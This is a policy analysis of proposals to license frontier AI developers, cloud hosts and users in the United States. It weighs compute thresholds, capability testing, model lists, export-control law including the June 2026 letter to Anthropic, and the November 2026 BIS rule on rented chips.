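ControlAI, an advocacy group that warns that AI could cause human extinction, proposes a full licensing system for the United States in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Congress would set up an independent agency, led by commissioners from both parties, to issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Cloud companies and data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. A board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications.

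The threshold for the compute licence is low. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a data centre with about a hundred of them would need a licence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, no longer in force, required reports only for clusters at least a thousand times more powerful. A data centre at ControlAI's threshold would take more than three years at full capacity to perform the 10²⁵ operations that trigger the training licence.

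The compute licence would therefore cover many facilities that could not realistically train a frontier model on their own. Some could still run one, because inference for a modest number of users takes far less hardware than training. ControlAI wants the licence to prevent unregulated development, but a threshold this low makes more sense as a control on use.

The application licence governs use directly. The insurer might need one for its claims assistant, and so might every other business that built software on the model. Automatic approval for applications similar to existing ones would shorten the queue. But the maker of a general chatbot would have to declare almost every purpose and sector, and a criminal could declare a harmless purpose. The licence seems better suited to ControlAI's other aim of stopping a company from getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and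 then selling it for others.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) had already proposed licences for both data centres and models. A developer would have to meet safety and security requirements before releasing a powerful model, which could then run only for permitted uses and only in a licensed AI data centre. Existing laws, such as the ban on discrimination in mortgage lending, would continue to cover applications. The proposal is an early version of certified access, since hosting a powerful model would require a licence.

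In an example from *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) suggests that Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith argues that rules for release alone would come too late for some risks, because a foreign government could steal a model from a badly protected data centre during training. But Smith warns that sprawling and complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

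### Licensed hosts abroad and vetted users

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closest to proposing certified hosts. Under its plan, the United States and its allies would train frontier models jointly with the leading companies. People in the member countries could then use each model through one central API. Alternatively, the project could send the weights only to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model for local use and offer access there. An international agency would check that licence holders did not copy the weights or give the model dangerous new abilities through further training. The project could also pass its older chips to licence holders.

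A central API would be more secure, while local hosts could respond faster and would satisfy governments that wanted their own copy. Belfield compares local hosts to nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant under inspectors' supervision. But weights are harder to guard than uranium, for the same reason they are harder to guard than pills, and every new licence holder would give thieves another target. Governments would have to decide whether a domestic copy was worth that risk, and the case for one looks weak for a country that mainly wants cheap and reliable service.

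Toh and Jain's scheme vets users instead of hosts and has three tiers. Anyone could use the lowest, AI for Learning. Users of the middle tier, AI for Exploration, would face identity checks that became stricter as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the highest, Full-Scale Frontier AI, through hosted services or similar agreements.

Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, assign models to tiers. They also consider letting developers assign their own models, which would be quick but unverified, and having regulators set thresholds in law, which would be slow and crude. The independent body would assess each model's capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes in the field where people would use it (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). Each assessment gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the model is placed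 in the highest of these: T = max(C, A, D, S). A developer therefore could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by describing it as educational.

The autonomy test could cover a lot of ordinary software. It runs from level 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, for one that can acquire resources or create further agents. Systems at level 3 act for long periods with delegated authority, and Toh and Jain would move these towards the top tier even if their other abilities were modest. Many coding and office assistants work this way in 2026. A regulator that applied the test strictly might have to vet thousands of businesses for tools they already use.

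Toh and Jain accept that weights will sometimes leak and that some developers abroad will publish theirs anyway. They expect tiers to slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but not to stop it.

### The case for the cloud provider

Most of these plans rely partly on cloud providers, even when another company needs the licence. Few companies can supply computing on the scale that frontier AI needs, and their data centres are too large to hide. They already keep customer accounts and billing records, and they can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. By supervising these few companies, a regulator could reach the many more businesses that depend on them. This argument works well for training AI models, but each part of it is weaker for using them.

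Belfield thinks regulators of frontier training could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use (civilian and military) item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

More companies could serve a finished model than could build one. Microsoft pointed out in 2023 that deploying GPT-4 took a lot of computing but did not require the highly specialised infrastructure needed to build it. Closed models have few hosts mainly because their developers share the weights with few companies. A certification law could forbid developers to share them with uncertified hosts, but this would not work for open-weight models. Ansari agrees that the argument for cloud providers as intermediaries applies to using models as well as training them, but considers this kind of control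 insufficient on its own, partly because open-weight models can run outside the big clouds.

**Visible infrastructure.** Belfield reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in a data centre with 16,000 H100 chips and 27 megawatts of power, and estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power plants. Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss a site that large. Belfield concedes that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

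A developer might try to hide a training run by dividing it among several providers, much as money launderers make many small deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult. Training a new generation of models has typically taken about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set just above the current generation, a developer would have to use more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one.

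A hacker who wants help with one attack can easily avoid notice by splitting a few hundred requests among several hosts. Some misuse, such as searching large amounts of code for security holes, may take enough computing for a provider to notice. But according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), it is uncertain whether even this would look unusual, or would continue to as ordinary customers used more computing too. A thief with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run one copy, which could fit in an ordinary server room.

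Visibility is also less useful when the data centre is in another country. Heim and colleagues warn that rules in one country could push customers, especially malicious ones, towards places with less scrutiny. They suggest that the United States and its allies could supply advanced chips only to countries that adopted similar rules. This might work as long as those countries had no other source of good chips, though Heim and colleagues acknowledge it could hurt American chipmakers.

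A developer that wants thousands of chips usually negotiates with a sales team, so the provider already knows who the developer is and has some idea of its plans. Egan and Heim expect their checks to be cheap partly for this reason, and partly because they expect most customers to fall far below or far above the threshold, with few borderline cases.

Businesses that use a finished model are far more numerous, and many spend little. Checking a large customer base can be expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. Certified AI providers would probably spend much less if the law restricted only a few models, but they could not rely on a high spending threshold to limit the number of checks.

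Privacy is also a bigger problem for monitoring use than for monitoring training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that customer checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme mostly concerns large companies, and that laws such as Europe's data protection regulation restrict company information less than personal data. That answer is reasonable for records of how many chips a developer rented, but not for a host that wants to read the prompts of individual people using a customer's chatbot.

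**The power to cut off customers** is the strongest part of the case. Providers already suspend accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. It is also more precise than a ban on exporting chips, because a cloud provider can see how much each customer uses, while a chip buyer can gradually assemble a large cluster from small purchases. Heim and Egan therefore recommend restrictions aimed at the heaviest users.

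But providers might not use this power unless the law requires it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), renting advanced chips through the cloud had become the easiest way for restricted organisations to get around the limits on buying them. The providers could have refused these customers but had little reason to turn away legal business.

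Cutting off a reseller also cuts off its honest customers, so the host might hesitate to do it over one bad user. A person who loses an account with one host can try another, unless the hosts share names. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on how competitors could share such information without breaking antitrust law.

### Clouds that build or sell their own models

The case for certifying cloud providers is strongest when they are independent of the AI companies they check, but often they aren't. Google trains and sells models from its own data centres, and Amazon has close financial ties to Anthropic, as Microsoft does to OpenAI.

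Egan and Heim left the details of in-house computing for further study, but thought large technology companies might reasonably keep the same records about themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules even to computing that a company describes as internal, but the company would then be checking itself. Providers and developers that are separate but closely linked also have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, a scheme for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers independent of their customers. Bank regulators have faced a similar problem with corporations that run their own banks.

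In-house data centres are less of a problem for a scheme that governs use, because a developer that sells its model through its own API is the host and can apply for the certificate itself. The regulator loses the independent check that a separate cloud provider would have given, but it can still inspect the developer and withdraw its certificate. The developer's internal use of the model would need a separate rule, since it involves no outside customer.

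A cloud company that sells its own models alongside those of its rivals has a different conflict of interest. Like the opioid distributors, it would be tempted to approve doubtful customers for its own models, but it would also have a reason to be too strict with customers who preferred a rival's. It might ask them for more paperwork, or use what it learned from the checks to win their business. Heim and colleagues point out that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform can compete on it, and suggest a similar approach for the cloud. At a minimum, the law could require the same checks for every restricted model on a service and bar sales staff from seeing the results.

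Microsoft already ran some of the world's largest AI data centres when it proposed licensing them, so it would have been well placed to benefit. It did say that companies running critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could build their own licensed facilities instead of using a large cloud provider. Microsoft's interest in the outcome is a good reason not to let cloud companies write the standard, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Egan and Heim see Microsoft's support for customer checks as useful goodwill, and also want the government to bring in outside experts so that it doesn't depend on the industry it regulates.

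### Dividing the duties

There is also a case for making the developer the main point of control, and *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) gives two reasons. The developer often knows more than anyone further down the chain about how it tested the model, what the model can do and which results suggest a catastrophic risk. It can also act before a dangerous ability spreads. But it may not know the rules where a customer operates, what the customer has promised in its contracts, or how much damage one automated action could do to the customer's business. A cloud host may not know these things either, and it knows less about the model.

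Therefore, no single company can carry the whole duty. The main certificate should probably go to the company that runs the inference, because all requests pass through its computers and it can stop answering them. AWS would need a certificate to offer Claude through Bedrock, and Anthropic would need one to offer Claude in Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic runs the model itself. This rule would avoid arguments about which company counts as "the provider".

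The developer could give its weights only to certified hosts and would have to share its safety test results with them. Resellers could register under lighter rules but would have to identify their customers when the host asked. A host that found an unregistered reseller would close that reseller's account.

Dividing the duties makes the law more complicated, which was Smith's worry. The insurer's claims assistant would involve a developer, a host and a reseller, all with legal duties, and each might blame the others after a failure. The law would have to assign responsibility for each kind of risk in advance, perhaps along these lines:

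| Risk | Best-placed link | Why | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training of a dangerous model | The company that runs the data centre | It can measure how much computing a job uses | In-house and foreign data centres |
| Theft of weights | The developer and every host with a copy | They control the computers that store the files | The best-resourced attackers |
| Dangerous abilities in a new model | The developer | It knows the model best and can retrain it or hold it back | Tests can miss abilities |
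| Misuse by a direct customer | The company that runs the inference | It can examine requests and stop answering | Customers who spread their requests across hosts |
| Misuse through a reseller | The reseller, under pressure from the host | It knows who bought the access | Unofficial resellers |
| Careless use in a bank or hospital | The business using the model | It knows the purpose and the local rules | It has little reason to report itself |
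| Misuse of an open-weight model | No reliable link | Users can run their own copies | Hosts can refuse only those who need to rent hardware |

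## Deciding which models are covered and by what law

The law has to define which models require a certificate before any company can apply for one. Too narrow a definition would leave dangerous models on open sale, while too broad a definition would make hosts vet customers who only want help with office work. The government also needs legal authority to enforce the rule. The United States had no statute written for this purpose when it restricted two models in June 2026, so it used export law, which may not cover the use of a model over the internet.

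### Counting training operations

A training-compute threshold is the easiest rule to apply. It covers every model trained with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate that number before training, and regulators don't have to judge what the model can do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety information, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure for its reporting rules.

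A threshold at that figure would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that these models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of them advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives scores.

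Anthropic did not give compute totals for individual models. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that several Opus models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that the more powerful Fable and Mythos models took more. In his calculations, Nesov assumed about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. If these guesses are right, a threshold at 10²⁶ would have covered the two models the government restricted in June and missed most of the others. That may be acceptable for a law meant only for the most dangerous models, but it would not stay acceptable for long.

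Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Nesov thinks methods that became available in 2026 made training roughly three times as efficient. If so, a developer using them could match Fable 5 with a third of the computing, or about 3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold. Further improvement would put an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

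| Model | Threshold at 10²⁶ | Threshold at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Missed | Covered, unless training took less than a tenth of 10²⁶ |
| Fable 5, if it took 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered |
| An equally capable model after one threefold gain (10²⁶) | Borderline | Covered |
| After two such gains (about 3.3 × 10²⁵) | Missed | Covered |
| After four such gains (about 3.7 × 10²⁴) | Missed | Missed |

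Anthropic has recommended the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

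A lower threshold gains time but covers more harmless models. The added burden would be small under a rule that required only reports and tests. It would be much larger under certified access, because every business that used one of those models would have to go through a certified host and its customer checks.

The law would also have to define how to count training computation. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, and Nesov's estimates switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the same training run could give different totals under different rules. Developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting again, and the law would need to count the earlier computation too. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by releasing each stage as a new model. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one,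 raises a harder problem because the small model may need little computation of its own but benefits from all the computation used to train the large one.

Regulators would need access to developers' records to check any of this. IT之家 notes that leading laboratories usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and that outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's.

Some harmful models are too small for any sensible threshold to cover. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed the case for restricting open-weight models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* points out that people make sexual images of children with models that have far fewer than the 10 billion weights in the government's definition of a dual-use model. Certified access would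 not restrict those models, so criminal law would have to deal with the people who misuse them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss would reflect some improvements in method that a count of operations does not. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss might therefore encourage developers to shift more of their effort to reinforcement learning.

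### Testing for dangerous abilities

Capability tests avoid the problem of training efficiency. For instance, a regulator could restrict any model that can break into a defended computer network without human help, however little it cost to train. But the result depends heavily on how the test is run.

Testers usually stop an AI agent once it has used a set amount of computing on a task. The UK AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising this limit changes both a model's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Modest limits may therefore make a model look safer than it is. If the official test allowed $50 of computing per attempt, a model might fail every task and go on general sale, and then might succeed for a criminal who spent $5,000. The law should set the limit near what a serious attacker could afford, although this would make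 testing more expensive.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once new models solve nearly every task in a test, the regulator can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models were improving rapidly at abilities useful for AI research and that these abilities were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A statute that named a particular test would soon be obsolete, so the law should describe the dangerous ability and let the regulator replace the test.

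Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards or without them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a dispute between the government and Anthropic over Fable 5, which is set apart from Mythos 5 by its safeguards. A tester had bypassed those safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about whether this made Fable dangerous. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

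If the law classified Fable only by testing it without safeguards, Fable could never go on general sale, however good its safeguards were. If only the protected product were tested, Fable could become restricted each time someone found a bypass and unrestricted again once Anthropic fixed it. A reasonable compromise would restrict the underlying model but let a certified host sell a protected version to the public once its safeguards had passed a separate test. Anthropic's policy already works roughly like this.

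Anthropic's reply also shows why the same test has to apply to every developer. Restricting one model does little good if customers can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model.

### Listing models and removing them

A list of model names is the clearest rule for hosts and customers, who can look up a model in seconds. The government can also add a name quickly. The June letter to Anthropic took this approach and applied only to the company's Mythos and Fable models.

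But developers release new versions every few months, and customers make variants by training models further. A useful list would have to cover each model's variants automatically, and the regulator would have to keep adding new models.

Lists can also be unfair. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other comparably capable models, and the government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block unacceptably dangerous models, but he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Drug law deals with this problem partly by setting criteria for the schedules as well as naming each controlled substance. An AI list would need published criteria too, and a way for developers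 to appeal.

The law also needs a way to remove models from the list. The European Union's AI Act is a partial precedent. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation adds safety duties but does not limit who may sell the model, so mistakes do less harm than they would under certified access.

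A certified-access law could put the burden of proof on the regulator by making each listing expire after a year unless new tests justified renewal. The regulator might have to let a listing lapse because safeguards or defences had improved, or because an open-weight model with the same abilities had appeared. In the second case the danger would remain, but the restriction would affect almost only law-abiding customers.

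None of these rules works well alone, but they can be combined fairly easily. Developers could be required to report and test models above a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, and the regulator could have the power to call in smaller ones. The test results would then determine which models to restrict, and hosts could check a public list of those models, with expiry dates. Most models above the threshold would never be restricted. Testing would be the weak point, since the regulator would have to finish it before customers came to depend on the model.

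### A licensing statute

A statute written for certified access could do the most. Congress could define a restricted model, decide which companies need certificates and require hosts to check American as well as foreign customers. It could also set deadlines for decisions and allow court appeals. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

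Current industry proposals focus on developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's latest principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. A law based on these principles would create much of the testing that certified access needs. It would still need rules for hosts and resellers, because a developer's risk assessment doesn't determine who may sell the finished model.

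A licensing statute would still have little hold on foreign hosts with no American business, which individuals could reach over the internet.

Rules on publishing weights might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Some commenters on NTIA's review argued that the First Amendment protects sharing weights, because some courts have protected publishing source code. Others disagree, including Rozenshtein, who wrote in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Requiring a certificate to run a hosted service would probably face a weaker free-speech objection, since the host is selling a service and need not publish anything. But a model's answers are text, and a law that restricted them by topic would invite a separate First Amendment challenge.

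### Buying only from compliant suppliers

Governments can influence suppliers without licensing them, by limiting what public money may buy. The closest example is gene synthesis, in which companies make DNA to order for laboratories. A customer could order part of a dangerous virus. Screening an order means comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking the customer if there is a match.

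The White House's 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening used research funding to spread this practice. Starting in April 2025, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. The suppliers had to screen orders, verify customers who wanted sequences of concern, report suspicious orders and keep records. The minimum length for screening was 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) at first, and was to fall to 50 in October 2026.

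In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In July the administration said in its AI Action Plan that it would keep the funding condition and enforce it, instead of relying on suppliers' own declarations. The deadline passed in August without a new version, which left laboratories without a settled standard for their purchases. Because the framework rested on executive policy, a new president could suspend it without asking Congress.

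A similar AI rule could require agencies, contractors and universities with federal grants to buy restricted models only from certified providers. The rule could take effect quickly, and suppliers that wanted publicly funded customers might apply the same checks to everyone if running two systems cost more. But someone planning a crime could buy from a supplier that had no publicly funded customers, as a privately funded buyer could order DNA from a company that doesn't screen.

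The government's interests as a buyer may also conflict with its interests as a regulator. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the US government proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI tools it buys however it wants. An agency that wants fewer limits on its own use of AI is an awkward choice to set the standard for other users.

### Voluntary agreements

Companies can agree within days to restrict a model, and their agreement can cover matters that no current law mentions, such as models a developer uses only internally. For example, Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits, with each company promising not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. But a company can leave the agreement, and a developer that never joined can sell or publish whatever it likes.

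The American framework of June 2026 is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit models for government review and states that it creates no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order, even though the company had given it early access to the model. The threat of such controls may persuade more companies to cooperate, but it gives them few of the protections that a statute would. When the firm wrote in late June, the government had not published the definitions or procedures for the reviews.

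| Route | Whom it can bind | Main gap | Main source of delay or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing statute | Hosts, developers and resellers within the country's reach | Foreign hosts with no domestic business | Congress must pass it |
| Export control | Anyone who sends a controlled item abroad or releases it to a foreign person | Domestic customers, and perhaps all remote use | The agency can act in a day and reverse itself as fast |
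| Purchasing rule | Public bodies, grant holders and their suppliers | Buyers using private money | A new administration can suspend it |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies that join | Everyone else | Any member can leave |

### Whether remote use is an export

American export law covers goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens in the United States.

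A customer in Toronto who uses a model in a Virginia data centre receives only text, while the weights stay in Virginia. Rozenshtein sets out three ways export law might apply here, and they lead to very different restrictions.

Weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are files a company could send abroad. But a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and not the Toronto customer, who never receives the weights.

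The government could instead treat certain answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If certain hacking tools are controlled, then instructions for building one might count as technology, whether a person or a model wrote them. This argument is fairly strong for working attack code, but it doesn't justify stopping a Canadian lawyer from using the model to summarise a contract. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

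Under the broadest reading, any foreign use of the running model is an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter used this reading and cited two legal grounds.

One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model is plausibly an "emerging technology". But the statute, much like the regulations, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify that other thing. Mayer Brown notes that this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, separately from its weights or source code. The regulations list "models" among the forms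 technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI.

The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The government had some factual basis for concern, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. It is much harder to explain why a provision about a few named countries should require a licence for every foreign person, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it that way.

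Both grounds also depend on treating API access as a release of the model to the user, which BIS had rejected for years. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no source code or controlled technology. The 2009 opinion concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's systems. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and software companies had widely relied on them.

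The June letter is a weak basis for such a large change, even though an agency can change its interpretation and these opinions answered questions from companies whose software could not write attack code. The government could argue that a model passes on something closer to expertise than ordinary software does. But the letter applied a new interpretation to one company while the published opinions still gave everyone else the opposite one.

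The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the question by amending the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate foreign remote access to items under its control. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

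Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to make a model a controlled item before it could restrict remote access to it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the January 2025 rule on chips and models, put the weights of some advanced closed models on the control list, but BIS removed that entry in November 2026. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use category 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, once it had worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. That would at least give all developers the same published rule.

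A court may not resolve the matter soon. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in June 2026 after losing access to Fable 5 (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). It asked the court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its powers under the statute. The case was pending when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

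Lifting the controls may have weakened the case, because courts generally don't rule on orders that no longer affect anyone. Legion could reply that the government might send another such letter and withdraw it before a judge could decide. The 2018 Act is another obstacle, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. If that exemption applies, Legion would have to show that the government acted clearly outside the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it reasoned badly.

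Export control is therefore an unreliable legal basis for certified access, even if the government eventually wins this argument. It is aimed at foreign recipients, so it does not cover an American criminal using a model from home. It also makes nationality the main test of a customer, although a Canadian hospital may be much safer than an unknown company in Delaware.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

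The United States has a firmer legal basis for controlling the chips that models run on. Chips are physical goods, and a licence can depend on what the buyer plans to do with them. BIS (2026) used this power to issue an interim rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

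The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would be included. BIS had already confirmed in May that an older licence requirement for buying chips also depends on where the parent company is headquartered, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

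"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

At full capacity, 760 of these chips would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a large frontier model on rented chips without a licence. But 760 H100s are more than enough to run a finished model for many customers.

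Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work across connected sites. It also applies to later changes of use. For example, a European data centre that bought chips to serve local banks could need a licence to rent them to a Chinese AI company. The rule still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server. Data centres that already provided enough computing to the affected companies to meet the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

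The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but it exempts some American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the rule brings much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

Chip licences can also require customer checks. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China made rigorous know-your-customer procedures a condition of a licence, so that buyers would prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). A government could similarly refuse chips to foreign hosts that did not meet the standard for certified providers. This might be the most practical way to extend certification abroad, provided that those hosts still needed American chips.

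The November rule requires a licence to move the chips or change their use, so BIS did not need the Remote Access Security Act or the disputed reasoning in the June letter. The rule does not classify renting computing power as an export. Wiley concludes that it narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it.

A licence for computing power also controls something different from a licence for model access. The chip rule would limit a Chinese company that wanted to train its own model on thousands of rented chips in Malaysia. It would not stop the same company from using an American model through an API, because those requests would use far too little computing to reach the threshold. Certified access could block the requests, but it would not prevent the company from training a rival model.

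| | Licensing computing power | Licensing model access |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator measures | Chips and the headquarters of the companies using them | The model's abilities, the customer and the use |
| Who needs the licence | The company exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips | The host that runs the restricted model |
| What it can prevent | Large-scale training or inference on rented chips | Use of a closed model by unapproved customers |
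| What it misses | Small amounts of computing, including most API use | New models trained elsewhere, and open-weight models |

Efficiency gains weaken the chip threshold for the same reason they weaken a training threshold. If developers can build equally capable models with a third of the computing power, 760 chips become as useful as about 2,300 were before. BIS would have to lower its limit repeatedly to keep the same effect, and each reduction would bring more ordinary cloud customers under the rule.

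## What a provider must prove to be certified

A host that applied to run a restricted model would have to show that it can protect the weights from theft and cut off one customer without interrupting service to the others. The closest precedent for a law on such hosts is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and gave up enforcing four months later. The rule covered exports and did not restrict American customers, but it specified in detail what a company had to prove before it could hold advanced chips or weights abroad. A regulator could reuse much of the text.

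### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. It applied at first to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. The control on a closed model would therefore have lapsed once someone released a better open-weight model. This would have removed pointless restrictions, but it would also have let a foreign developer end an American control by releasing a strong open-weight model.

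Under BIS (2025), companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could move weights without a licence to any facility that met the rule's security conditions, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Licence applications from other companies would have faced a presumption of denial.

A company that wanted to build data centres abroad with advanced American chips could apply to become a "validated end user". Approval spared it a separate licence for each shipment. The rule offered two kinds:

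| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies from the US and the 18 partners | Companies from anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| Where the approval applied | Everywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries | One country |
| Limit on size | A share of the company's own computing power | Roughly 40,000 H100 chips per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
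| Other governments | No assurances needed to apply | BIS could seek assurances from the host government first |
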